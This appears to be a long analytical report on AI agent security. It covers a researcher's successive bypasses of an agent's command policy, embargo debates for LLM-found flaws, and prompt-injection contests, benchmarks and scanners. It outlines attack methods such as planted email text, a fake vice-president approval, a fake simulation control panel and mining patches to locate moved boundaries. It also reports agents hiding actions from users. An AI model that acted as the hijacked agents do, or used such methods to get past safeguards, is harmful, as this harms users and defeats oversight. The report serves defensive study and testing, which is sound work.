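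Meged reported several such flaws to Anthropic, one after another. Anthropic patched each one, and each patch changed its definition of what the agent could safely do. "The patch itself would tell us where the boundary had moved," he said, so he knew where to look next. By the last round he could extract secrets without writing anything, or leaving a log entry, or making the agent contact a machine he controlled. He stresses that the fixes weren't lazy and that each closed the hole he had reported.

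Anthropic paid a bounty in each round. Meged thinks the company was right to pay, but that paying per bypass misleadingly suggests each finding is closed while the underlying weakness remains. Since Anthropic's terms allow only one bounty per underlying cause, the repeated payments suggest that the company saw the bypasses as separate flaws, whereas Meged saw them as different attacks on the same weakness.

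Google responded differently to a flaw in its agent, Gemini CLI, which had failed to enforce a restriction set by the operator, even in the configuration Google recommends for handling untrusted text. OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026), a copy of Google's advisory, dates the advisory to 24 April, about three months before Meged went public, and gives the flaw the highest possible severity score, 10.0. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* explains that earlier versions, when run without a person present, automatically trusted the folder they were working in and loaded settings from it. An outsider who could put a file in that folder could therefore influence how the agent ran. Google changed how the program handles trust in such folders and warned that the update might disrupt existing automated workflows.

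In Codex, OpenAI's agent, a sandbox blocks changes to a list of important locations. Meged found that in a job with several stages, one stage can leave behind a file that the next treats as trustworthy. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that OpenAI tightened the workflows in its own repository and documented AGENTS.md, the file of standing instructions, as untrusted input. Documentation is the weakest of these responses because it protects only operators who read it and change their setup. The article warns that organisations with similar default configurations may still be at risk from all three agents.

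### Local patches and redesign

Meged recommends checking trust again wherever the program uses a result. A command that only reads a file may be harmless while the output stays inside the agent, but the harness should check again before posting that output publicly. A comparable redesign of OpenClaw would require all 15 messaging channels to use one shared check of who may do what.

It still makes sense to start with a local patch. The known attack keeps working until a fix is ready, and a local patch can be ready quickly. A small change is easier to review than a new architecture, and people who run modified copies can adopt it. It is also less likely to break anything. Google had to warn users that its new treatment of folders might stop their automated jobs from working, and some operators will presumably delay the upgrade and remain exposed. A redesign also brings new code, which will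 have new flaws. Many tool servers depend on one or two volunteers, who may already be struggling with machine-generated reports and have no time to rebuild the program.

Some local patches also stop more than one attack. Sun and colleagues compare how tool-server developers protect sensitive operations. The strongest method is to pass the command and its values to the operating system separately, much as parameterised queries do for databases. Lists of permitted values work only if they are complete. A maintainer who uses the strongest method can repair one function and be reasonably sure that nobody will get around the repair by writing the same attack differently.

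The argument for redesign is strongest when a flaw lies in an assumption that many parts of the program share. Each patch to OpenClaw's command policy left the assumption in place, so researchers could look for another spelling that the policy didn't recognise. Public patches may even help attackers, since Meged used them as a guide. The problem is hard to see in advisories, CVE identifiers and bounties because they count flaws one at a time, and a maintainer can fix every listed flaw without removing the weakness that produced them.

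When maintainers fix a flaw, they can also search the rest of the code for the same mistake, which takes much less work than a redesign. Judging by Zhang and colleagues' scanning rules, such searches could have caught many of OpenClaw's later flaws before outsiders reported them, but they would also have raised many false alarms. They wouldn't have helped as much with chains of individually reasonable decisions like those Meged exploited, because no single line of code contains the mistake.

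Some of the redesign for tool servers could be done in the protocol, which would protect users of servers whose maintainers never respond. He and colleagues want clearer security guidance in MCP alongside fixes to individual servers. Sun and colleagues suggest having the framework inspect every tool call and reject arguments that match known attacks, or limit which operations each tool can perform. Limiting operations looks more promising, because a filter for known attacks would again judge text by its appearance, and attackers could get around it as they got around OpenClaw's command policy.

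There is better evidence that local patches leave related routes open than that a redesign would close them. Google's new trust rules have been public only since April, and the proposals for OpenClaw and MCP mostly haven't been implemented. It seems sensible to patch every confirmed flaw immediately, and to treat a second bypass of the same check as a reason to question the assumption behind that check. By that standard, OpenClaw's command policy was due for a redesign in February, when it already had 46 advisories.

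## How long to keep a flaw secret when machines can find it too

An embargo protects users only as long as nobody else finds the flaw. When finding a flaw took an expert weeks of reading code, others seemed unlikely to find it before the fix was ready, so a few months of secrecy looked safe. Language models can now search source code for flaws, and anyone who runs one on the same program may find the same flaws. In spring 2026, open-source maintainers began debating whether embargoes still made sense. Their debate was about conventional bugs, such as those in an agent's harness, and only part of it applies to prompt injections and jailbreaks.

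### The discussion on oss-security

Jeremy Stanley helps coordinate vulnerability reports for OpenStack, a set of programs for running data centres. On 28 April he wrote to oss-security, a public mailing list, that researchers using LLMs were sending his projects a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, worried that companies running LLM services may train on what users type, so a service could pass details of a secret flaw to other users. He also worried that if one researcher found a flaw with a model, others probably could too. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find such flaws, and to stop handling them in secret.

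The worry about training data looks weak for now. Dahlman (2026) replied that even 90 days is probably too short for training data to be a primary concern. Stanley later relayed colleagues' estimate that new data takes about six months to reach a public model, which is twice the maximum embargo in his projects. He doubted that every service was that slow or would remain so.

Lang, who works on cryptography at Red Hat, also reported that independent groups using LLMs were finding the same flaws within the embargo period. Bagnall (2026) says maintainers of Samba, a file-sharing program, receive "maybe a third" of valid security bugs more than once. Both reports are impressions rather than careful counts. ROI AI (2026), a company that reports flaws found with LLMs, considers duplicates useful because they show maintainers what to fix first. It had sent OpenStack a dozen reports and says Stanley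 had not called any of them invalid or duplicate.

How soon a second person finds a flaw probably depends on how hard the first search was. Dahlman distinguishes between a flaw found with a small model on a desktop computer and one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computation to find. Tarreau (2026), a Linux kernel developer, thinks persistence matters more than model size, because an attacker can run a small model repeatedly. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, expects openly available models to catch up with the best ones in one to three months. If he is right, someone else may find even an expensive flaw before a 90-day embargo ends.

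Stanley also considered making reports public for practical reasons. His team was handling so many private reports that it was accidentally breaking embargoes before fixes were ready or distributors had enough warning. If the reports were public, more people could help. But he decided to keep embargoes for cases that need them.

### What the Linux kernel and CPANSec decided

The Linux kernel's developers went further and adopted a rule that any security bug found by AI is public. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, proposed it in a message of 6 May, which Peisach (2026) reproduces in *Documentation*. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reported that the rule became part of the documentation for Linux 7.1. The kernel's *Security bugs* requires anyone who used AI to identify a bug to treat it as public. The developers explain that several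 researchers find such bugs at once, "often on the same day".

When a bug is treated as public, the reporter describes it openly but withholds the reproducer (the code or steps that trigger it), sharing that privately with the maintainers if they ask. Developers release fixes for public bugs immediately. For other bugs, they may hold a finished fix for seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, so that companies can test it and prepare a large rollout. Coopersmith (2026) listed the maintainers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, three programs that look up internet addresses, among those who seemed to agree with Stanley.

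CPANSec, the security group for Perl's archive of add-on modules, cut its default embargo from 28 days to 14, though maintainers can ask for more time (CPANSec, 2026). It considers immediate publication unfair to volunteers and a long delay unfair to users, who could take precautions even without a fix.

CPANSec also says that consensus in the security community is leaning towards 14 days, and cites Dahlman's message as an example. But Dahlman was mentioning an existing limit, not proposing a new one, and he argued against giving up embargoes. The limit applies to the private mailing lists that give distributors of Linux and similar systems advance notice of flaws, and it is much older than the present debate. In January 2012, Openwall (2012), which runs the lists, relaxed a 14-day maximum to up to 19 days for flaws reported on a Thursday or Friday, so that disclosure could move to a Monday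 or Tuesday. The current maximum, given in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, is again 14 days, with fewer than seven preferred.

These limits also run from different starting points:

| | Longest embargo | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel security team | 7 days, exceptionally 14; none for bugs found with AI | The start of the release process, once a fix exists |
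| Distributors' lists | 14 days | The first message to the list |
| CPANSec | 14 days by default, longer on request | The first contact with the author |

A flaw that takes 30 days to fix could stay secret for 37 days under the kernel's ordinary rule, but for only 14 under CPANSec's default.

### A model of rediscovery

The length of an embargo can greatly affect whether a flaw stays secret. As an illustration, suppose that other people find the flaw independently of one another, at a constant average rate of r per day. The chance that nobody else finds it during an embargo of T days is then exp(−rT). If someone rediscovers the flaw once every 60 days on average, r is 1/60. The chance that nobody else finds it is then exp(−14/60), about 79%, for a 14-day embargo and exp(−90/60), about 22%, for a 90-day embargo.

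| Average time to rediscovery | 7 days | 14 days | 28 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 99% | 98% | 96% | 88% |
| 60 days | 89% | 79% | 63% | 22% |
| 10 days | 50% | 25% | 6% | Under 0.1% |

The true rediscovery rate, r, is unknown, but Bagnall's estimate for Samba allows a rough calculation. If people report a third of valid flaws again during the time T that maintainers spend working on them, the chance of no repeat report, exp(−rT), is two thirds, so rT is about 0.41. Each flaw would then be rediscovered about once every 74 days if T is 30 days, or once every 222 days if T is 90 days. The actual rate would be higher, because attackers who find a flaw don't report it.

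The model also counts every rediscovery as a failure, although a second honest finder does no harm. If attackers made one in ten rediscoveries, and rediscoveries happened every 60 days on average, an attacker would find the flaw every 600 days on average. The probability that no attacker finds it during a 90-day embargo would then be 86%.

A more serious problem is that the rate of rediscovery differs from flaw to flaw. Suppose half of all flaws are easy, with a rediscovery every five days on average, and half are hard, with one every 500 days. Then 52% of flaws stay secret through a 14-day embargo and 42% through a 90-day one. Shortening the embargo gains little, because other people find nearly all the easy flaws within two weeks, while most of the hard ones would have stayed secret for three months. This is a reason to ask how much effort the discovery took, as Dahlman does, rather than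 set one period for every flaw. The kernel's rule is cruder, since it treats a flaw that a model found in minutes like one that took weeks of expensive searching.

### Publishing before users can upgrade

Publishing early lets attackers learn about a flaw before users can remove it. Suppose a flaw takes 30 days to fix and most users upgrade within 20 days of the fix. If the maintainers publish on day 14, attackers can read about the flaw for 36 days before most users are safe, compared with 20 days if the maintainers wait for the fix.

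In return for those 16 days, the maintainers accept the risk that an attacker finds the flaw between day 14 and day 30. If attackers find such a flaw once in 600 days on average, that risk is under 3%, and waiting looks clearly better. If they find it once in ten days, the risk is about 80%, and little secrecy is left to protect. Thirty days is not an extreme assumption, since Shi and colleagues found that repairs to tool servers took 37 days on average.

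Early publication can still help users who can switch off the vulnerable feature or block access to it. CPANSec's 14-day policy depends on users being able to do this, so it makes more sense for flaws where they can.

Once a fix is ready, further delay is harder to defend, but Bagnall points out that LLMs also make it easier to build an attack from a patch. If one distributor ships the fix a week after the others, its users may be in danger for that week. He therefore sees a case for coordinating the release of fixes, even if disclosure is not coordinated.

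Tarreau prefers to release the fix at once and leave unneeded details out of its description. In an exchange that Greg KH (2026) quotes, Yves-Alexis Perez objected that omitting details also hides security fixes from distributors, who don't have time to examine every change in every project. An attacker interested in one program can have a model read all its changes, so vague descriptions may hinder defenders more than attackers.

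### The load on maintainers

Much of the impatience with embargoes comes from the work they cause. Open Source Security (2026) estimates, admittedly without data, that an embargoed report takes ten times the effort of an ordinary bug. Torvalds complained that reports of bugs found by AI had made the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable" (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*, 2026). The kernel's developers say that most reports sent to the security team describe ordinary bugs mistaken for security bugs.

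William Woodruff, whom Valsorda quotes, sorts well over a dozen reports a week and says that many describe a genuine defect with an unclear effect on a typical user. Real but minor bugs may therefore take up as much of the maintainers' time as invented ones. These minor bugs are also the easiest to remove from the embargo system. Open Source Security suggests treating low- and medium-severity flaws like any other bug, and raising the severity if someone finds a way to combine them.

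Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, goes further. He argues that maintainers owed reporters a quick answer because reporters brought rare insight and kept it confidential. Now that maintainers and attackers can run the same models, he says, the insight and the confidentiality are both worth less, and the scarce resource is the time needed to establish which findings are real. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, suspended their reporting channels for a month. Valsorda at first argued that this went too far, but he later wrote that he could no longer defend answering reports as the best way to protect users.

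He accepts that extremely severe flaws and reports from trusted people still need special treatment. A project with no private channel would have trouble providing it. Making reports public can also discourage finders. ROI AI says OpenStack published a serious flaw that ROI AI had reported, and that it would not have reported the flaw if it had known this would happen. Dahlman doubts that publication would even save work, because it doesn't produce a fix and forces maintainers to drop whatever else they are doing.

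### Money and AI-written fixes

*Policy Pulse* (2026) describes a programme with $100 million in credits for using a model and $4 million for open-source security. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, over 99% of them unpatched at disclosure. The credits can be used to write patches as well as find flaws, but they don't pay volunteers for the hours they spend checking those patches and flaws.

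Maintainers already use models to write fixes. *Agents on the Patch Path* searched the commits cited in GitHub's reviewed advisories for signs of coding agents, and found 448 advisories with a commit that credits one. Including 21 cases with weaker evidence, these advisories made up 1.0% of those published in 2025 and between 6.4% and 9.9% of those published in each month from July to September 2026. The figures are approximate because some projects remove such credits when they merge a change, and a credited commit may contain a test rather than the fix.

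GitHub did not review these advisories any faster. For those that maintainers had published on GitHub, the median wait for review was 7.4 days, compared with 5.3 days for others from the same weeks. This is the time GitHub takes to check an advisory that is already public, so it doesn't measure how quickly anyone wrote the patch or whether it works.

GitHub's automatic alerts to affected projects depend on its review of security advisories, and the queue for review has grown. By 23 September, its database held 10,492 reviewed advisories from 2026, compared with fewer than 3,700 for each of the three previous years. For advisories published first in a project's own repository, the median wait for review rose from 0.4 days in January to 41.4 days in September. A maintainer who shortens an embargo by two weeks may therefore do little for users who rely on the alerts and wait six weeks to receive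 one.

The kernel's developers ask people who find bugs with AI to propose a fix and test it, since many tools are better at writing code than at evaluating it. May (2026) warns that simple, good-looking patches can hide serious security problems, citing a 2006 change to Debian's version of the encryption software OpenSSL. A maintainer with a 14-day deadline has less time to notice such problems.

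Writing the fix with a public LLM service could also expose the embargoed flaw. Stanley thinks developers should avoid this, but many maintainers in his projects rely on LLMs so heavily that they resist the restriction. Under some business licences, providers promise to keep one customer's data from reaching another, which would help if they keep that promise.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds a duty to report to authorities. Santiago Ruano Rincón, quoted by the senior kernel developer Greg KH, says that manufacturers' reporting obligations under Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026 and that the full regulation will apply from December 2027. Greg KH predicts few reports at first and a flood in December 2027, when, on his reading, the "stewards" that support open-source projects will have to report every security issue they have fixed.

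That reading is probably too broad, since the reporting duty in Article 14 covers severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. At least one attacker already knows about those vulnerabilities despite the embargo, so reporting them to an authority gives up little secrecy. Greg KH also hopes distributors will be able to follow the reports as a feed of security fixes. That would partly answer Perez's objection, provided distributors can see the reports.

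### Prompt injections and jailbreaks

All of this applies directly to bugs in harnesses and tool servers, including the hundreds in OpenClaw's advisories. It is less clear how often people rediscover a prompt injection or a jailbreak, because the maintainers on oss-security were counting duplicates of software bugs. AI vendors could estimate the rate. Anthropic, for example, pays only for the first report of a vulnerability, so it must already be identifying duplicates.

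If a flaw has no final fix, an embargo that lasts "until it is fixed" may never end. At one rediscovery per 60 days, the chance that a flaw stays secret for a year is about 0.2%, so a developer who indefinitely forbids a researcher to discuss a jailbreak can't assume that nobody else will find it. The kernel's embargo period would not work either, because it starts only when a fix exists. CPANSec's period fits better because it starts when the finder notifies whoever is responsible, and they can ask for an extension if a new filter or retraining needs more time.

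Once the vendor of a hosted service has added a filter, it doesn't need to keep the flaw secret while users upgrade. Publishing the exact text of the attack is still risky, because variations on it may work. The kernel's practice of describing the bug but withholding the reproducer therefore suits these flaws well, except that the text may have to stay private after the embargo ends.

Early publication is most useful for prompt injections, because a company that learns roughly how attackers can mislead its agent can remove the agent's access to mail or files the same day. Users can do much less about a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions. It is mainly the developers of other affected models who can act on it, and the finder or a coordinator can warn them privately.

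## Shared testing through contests, benchmarks and joint exercises

Vendors can attack their own products before outsiders report flaws, but each vendor then learns only from the attacks tried on its own product. Many of those attacks also work on other products. Lambda, a cloud-computing company, ran a prompt-injection contest with the University of California, Berkeley, and sorted the 1,433 winning attacks into groups. According to Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, a meaningful share of these attacks didn't depend on the application. A fake approval from a vice-president got past an expense assistant, and much the same trick made a supply agent order fifty times too much.

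A shared collection of attacks is useful to everyone, but it becomes less effective as developers train their models to resist those attacks. Ye and colleagues' tests of OpenAI's models showed that a good score against known attacks does little to predict how a model will handle a new one. Testers therefore need both a common test and a steady supply of new attacks. They get these from public contests, benchmarks, open-source tools and government institutes, which differ in who supplies the attacks and who sees the results.

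### The agent contest of spring 2025

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a website, the Arena, where anyone can attack AI models for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest held there from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sponsored the contest alongside developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

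Participants attacked 22 models, some not yet released, which were shown to them under false names. Each model ran an agent with simulated tools and a set of rules. Participants tried to make the agent break the rules in one of 44 scenarios, for example by showing one patient another patient's medical records. They could write to the agent directly or plant text in material it would read. Software judged the entries, and experts from the UK and US institutes could decide appeals.

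Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Participants got every model to misbehave in every way the contest asked for. Indirect injections had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. Zou and colleagues calculated the overall rate of 12.7% per user session. Only about 3.4% of individual attempts succeeded, and the rates differ because one session can presumably contain several attempts.

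The $171,800 in prizes influenced which attacks people submitted. Gray Swan set aside $10,000 for over-refusals, where an agent turns down a legitimate request. This was sensible because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly secure. The ten people with the most successes also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. But rewarding the number of successes gives people a reason to pick easy targets and reuse attacks that already work. In a different contest, Gray Swan accepted an attack only if it worked in every one of several test cases, and about 7% of submissions passed.

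### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Anthropic proposed the next large contest, which focused on planted text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on its first round, which lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with tools such as email, 15 involved coding agents and eight involved agents that operated a graphical interface.

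In a typical scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages, and the attacker controls the text of one marketing email. The attack has to make the assistant mark an important message about a contract deadline as read without telling the user. Most earlier tests checked only for the harmful action, but people tend to read only an agent's final answer, so an attack they can't see there is more dangerous. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged whether the answer concealed it.

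The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. After watching the agent respond, they chose 67,634 attempts to submit for judging, and 8,648 of these succeeded. The success rate is therefore 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use the first figure, which ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. (The published rates leave out four warm-up scenarios.)

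Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound, because a real attacker would rarely see the whole conversation or know exactly which tool call to target. The contestants did have more information, but the rates are averages over all their attempts, including half-finished ideas, and many of the hundreds of contestants were presumably beginners. A skilled attacker could well do better than 0.5%. Some vendors put filters around their models, and the organisers asked them to switch these off, so the contest tested the models rather than the products people use.

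Anthropic's models came out best, and its role in proposing the contest and commenting on its design may have helped them. The models' false names, which differed for each participant, prevented participants from going easy on a particular vendor, but they couldn't prevent a sponsor from influencing the choice of scenarios. However, Anthropic's models had also been the most robust in the spring contest, so there is no strong reason to suspect the result.

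### Transfer, and who gets the attacks

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Of the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues had seen the same pattern in the spring. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. In these attacks, the participant told the model that it was in a simulation and gave it a fake control panel.

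An attack that beats the strongest model is thus a warning to every other vendor. The contest's data rules don't make much use of this:

| Who | What they receive |
|---|---|
| UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | All attacks |
| Participating developers | Attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download |
| The public | The scenarios and testing software, and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that failed against every closed model |

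Under these rules, OpenAI wouldn't receive the attacks that beat Opus 4.5, although at least 44% of them also work on its models. It would have to find them itself or learn of them elsewhere, such as through the Frontier Model Forum's exchange. A small company that builds on someone else's model gets only the 95 weakest attacks, though it can ask Gray Swan to run the full set. There are good reasons not to publish working attacks, but they seem weaker as reasons to withhold them from a developer that already belongs to the contest, at least once the competitors whose models were beaten have had time to respond. The two institutes have what they would need to send such warnings, but the published arrangements don't mention any.

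The contest has since become a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the developer Reflection, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. Each round is supposed to have new scenarios and the latest models. In October, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the relaunched Arena offers $300,000 in prizes. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week bounty for indirect injections against agents in the harnesses that customers use. This fills the largest gap in the earlier contests, which had not tested those harnesses.

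### AgentDojo and how a fixed test ages

The main advantage of a benchmark over a contest is that everyone can run the same fixed set of tasks. Researchers at ETH Zurich built AgentDojo, an early benchmark for agents. It simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. The agent works on an ordinary task whose data contains an indirect injection, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted instruction.

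CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the AgentDojo benchmark. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest attack supplied with the benchmark worked 11% of the time. CAISI staff and testers from UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model using some of the benchmark's office tasks, and tried them on others they had set aside. The best new attack worked 81% of the time, so the earlier low score came mostly from the age of the supplied attacks. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's other three settings without being adapted to them.

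CAISI also spent several days repairing and extending AgentDojo. Some scenarios had bugs, and the benchmark had no tasks in which an agent ran a malicious program or sent a user's files to a stranger. CAISI added such tasks and published its version. Most users of a benchmark won't do this work, and bugs in the scenarios can affect every score they compute.

Zou and colleagues built a successor, the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, from 4,700 of the attacks in the spring contest. With one attempt per scenario, attacks on the 19 models they tested succeeded in 20 to 60% of scenarios. With ten attempts, the success rate approached 100% for most models. Zou and colleagues planned to keep the leaderboard private and update it with later contests so that developers could not tune their models to it.

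About a year later, the benchmark no longer seems difficult for the best models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's test results, reports that the attack success rate on ART against Claude Mythos Preview was 0.1% with one attempt and close to zero even with 100. The model may be much more robust, or Anthropic may have trained it on very similar attacks, and the score alone doesn't show which. Either way, a benchmark on which attacks almost never succeed can't show whether the next model is better.

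### Current results

Gray Swan's newer benchmark uses attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results from July 2026, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds a result for Claude Opus 4.8. Each result is the share of cases in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeded.

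| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic made these results public and stood to benefit from them. Gray Swan has since begun publishing its own results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The company keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection at launch, with an attack success rate of 2.3% within 15 attempts, just ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's models. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last with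 94.3%. Opus 5's figure from July would have placed it first, so the two sets of results probably come from different versions of the test and shouldn't be combined in one ranking.

Google's models rose from last place in the first Arena round to first place in about a year. This fits a finding from both contests that robustness depends more on how a developer trains a model than on how capable the model is. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation across the Arena models between attack success rates and scores on a test of scientific knowledge (r = −0.31, not statistically significant with so few models).

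Gray Swan says that it funds its own public evaluations and controls what it publishes. It also works for the companies it grades, and is releasing 12 new benchmarks that it developed with Nvidia. Nvidia ranked last, which suggests that this work didn't improve its score. The test items are private, so developers can't tune their models to them, but outsiders can't check the scores either and have to trust Gray Swan.

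Developers' own reports are even harder to compare, and a buyer can learn almost nothing from them about which product is safer. VentureBeat compared them in 2026. Anthropic reported injection tests for Opus 4.8 in four settings and showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks on its connectors to outside services. Google published no injection test for Gemini 3, and Meta used AgentDojo.

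### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that makes shared tests for AI, has a benchmark for jailbreaks. Goel, Parrish and colleagues introduced version 0.5 in *AILuminate Security*. The benchmark gives a system each harmful request twice, first plainly and then with a jailbreak added. The result is the difference between the two safety scores, which MLCommons calls resilience. This comparison distinguishes a model that was never safe from one whose safeguards fail under attack.

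The published results are much less useful to a buyer. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that no system earned the top safety grade and that three earned the second, "Very Good", but it doesn't identify them. MLCommons also withholds the attacks, tests only English text in a single exchange, and warns that its automatic graders still make too many errors for high-stakes decisions. It planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, but in June it still listed version 0.5 as a draft. Removing the names probably made vendors more willing to accept an unfinished test, but it also gives a vendor with a poor grade little reason to improve it.

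Real attackers keep talking after the first exchange. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared 15 models and argues that single-exchange tests such as AILuminate systematically understate the risk from an attacker who tries again. It suggests human review of any model whose attack success rates differ by more than 15 percentage points between kinds of test.

### One attempt or a hundred

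Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

A seemingly negligible success rate can therefore be a serious problem for an agent that reads thousands of outside messages a day. But published results show that real attempts are seldom independent. The first row below comes from Schneier, and the next two come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The fourth repeats Anthropic's figures for an agent operating a graphical interface, and the last comes from CAISI, which tried five attacks 25 times each.

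| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Observed | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | 80% | Almost 100% |

In every row, repetition helped the attacker less than the formula predicts, probably because the model is consistently weaker in some scenarios than in others. Suppose attacks succeed on 10% of attempts in one scenario out of ten and never succeed in the other nine. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 1%, but 100 attempts per scenario will succeed in only about 10% of the scenarios.

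However, an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, so later attempts may succeed more often than earlier ones. Someone who finds a text that works can also send it to many people. But attackers can't always make a hundred attempts. A jailbreaker can keep trying until the developer closes the account, while a stranger who sends a hundred calendar invitations will probably be noticed and may never learn which of them worked. It therefore makes sense to measure success at several numbers of attempts, rather than rely on the formula, and to report each result, as Anthropic does, so that readers can pick the one that fits their situation.

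### Scanning with garak, PyRIT and Inspect

People can also use free tools to test a product themselves, without waiting for a contest that includes it. One such tool is garak, a scanner that Nvidia maintains. The user chooses a model and some probes, which are sets of prompts that each target one kind of weakness. The scanner sends each prompt several times and passes the answers to detectors, which check for signs that the attack worked. It then reports the model's failure rate for each probe.

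Microsoft's PyRIT provides components for building attacks. A tester can use it to translate or encode an attack, or have a second model read the target's answers and write the next message, so that the attack develops over a conversation. Inspect, from UK AISI, is a general framework for evaluations. The user supplies the tasks, the way the model should work on them and a scoring method, and Inspect can run an agent with tools in an isolated environment. CAISI connected AgentDojo to Inspect, so others can run AgentDojo's scenarios without building their own testing software.

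Maintainers and volunteers supply the attacks in these tools. Only the person who runs a scan sees the result, unless they choose to publish it. A company can therefore test an unreleased product in private, but it can also withhold a bad result.

A clean scan shows only that the scanner's attacks failed on that day in that configuration. The attacks are public, so the model's developer has probably trained against many of them. A detector that searches for certain phrases can miss a harmful answer that is worded differently. If the tester connects the scanner to the model alone, the scan leaves out the harness, the tools and the user's data, so it would have missed the Gemini calendar leak.

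A small scan can also miss a weakness by chance. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, a rough 95% upper limit. After 300 failures, the rate could still be 1%, as in the calculation above. This limit assumes that the attacks in the scan resemble those a real attacker would use, but a determined attacker will look for different ones.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

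The usual way to test a defence is to run a published set of attacks with and without it and report the drop in successful attacks. A real attacker would find out how the defence works and change the attack until it gets through. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections by adapting attacks to them in this way. The adapted attacks got past these defences, including some whose developers had reported that no attack succeeded. Those developers may have measured accurately, but they had measured resistance to people who didn't know about the defence.

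Newer defences are also vulnerable to attacks that adapt to them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested about ten defences on each of two kinds of web agent, using deceptive elements such as pop-ups. Attacks adapted to each defence took over the agents in about 92% of cases on average. Success rates rose most where fixed attacks had been least successful, as with SnapGuard, a defence that had held fixed attacks to 15.9% in one test. The rate for another defence, DeAction, rose only from 70.4% to 74.1%, but it had offered little protection even against fixed attacks.

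The defenders' best reply is that models themselves have improved. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports no successful attack on its browser agent in 129 test scenarios. That is much better than one would have expected two years earlier, but by the rule above it is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 2.3%, and Anthropic ran the test on its own product. OpenAI had said the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Schneier thinks preventing it is impossible in general, but that vendors are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

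Defenders can also object that the adaptive tests are unrealistic. The attacker usually gets many attempts, quick feedback and knowledge of the defence, and the tests often cover one defence at a time, while a real product has several. This is a fair reason not to treat 92% as a forecast, but a weaker one for going back to fixed attacks. Meged learned where Anthropic's defences lay by studying its patches, so attackers do get such knowledge, and a vendor can't count on every attacker giving up early.

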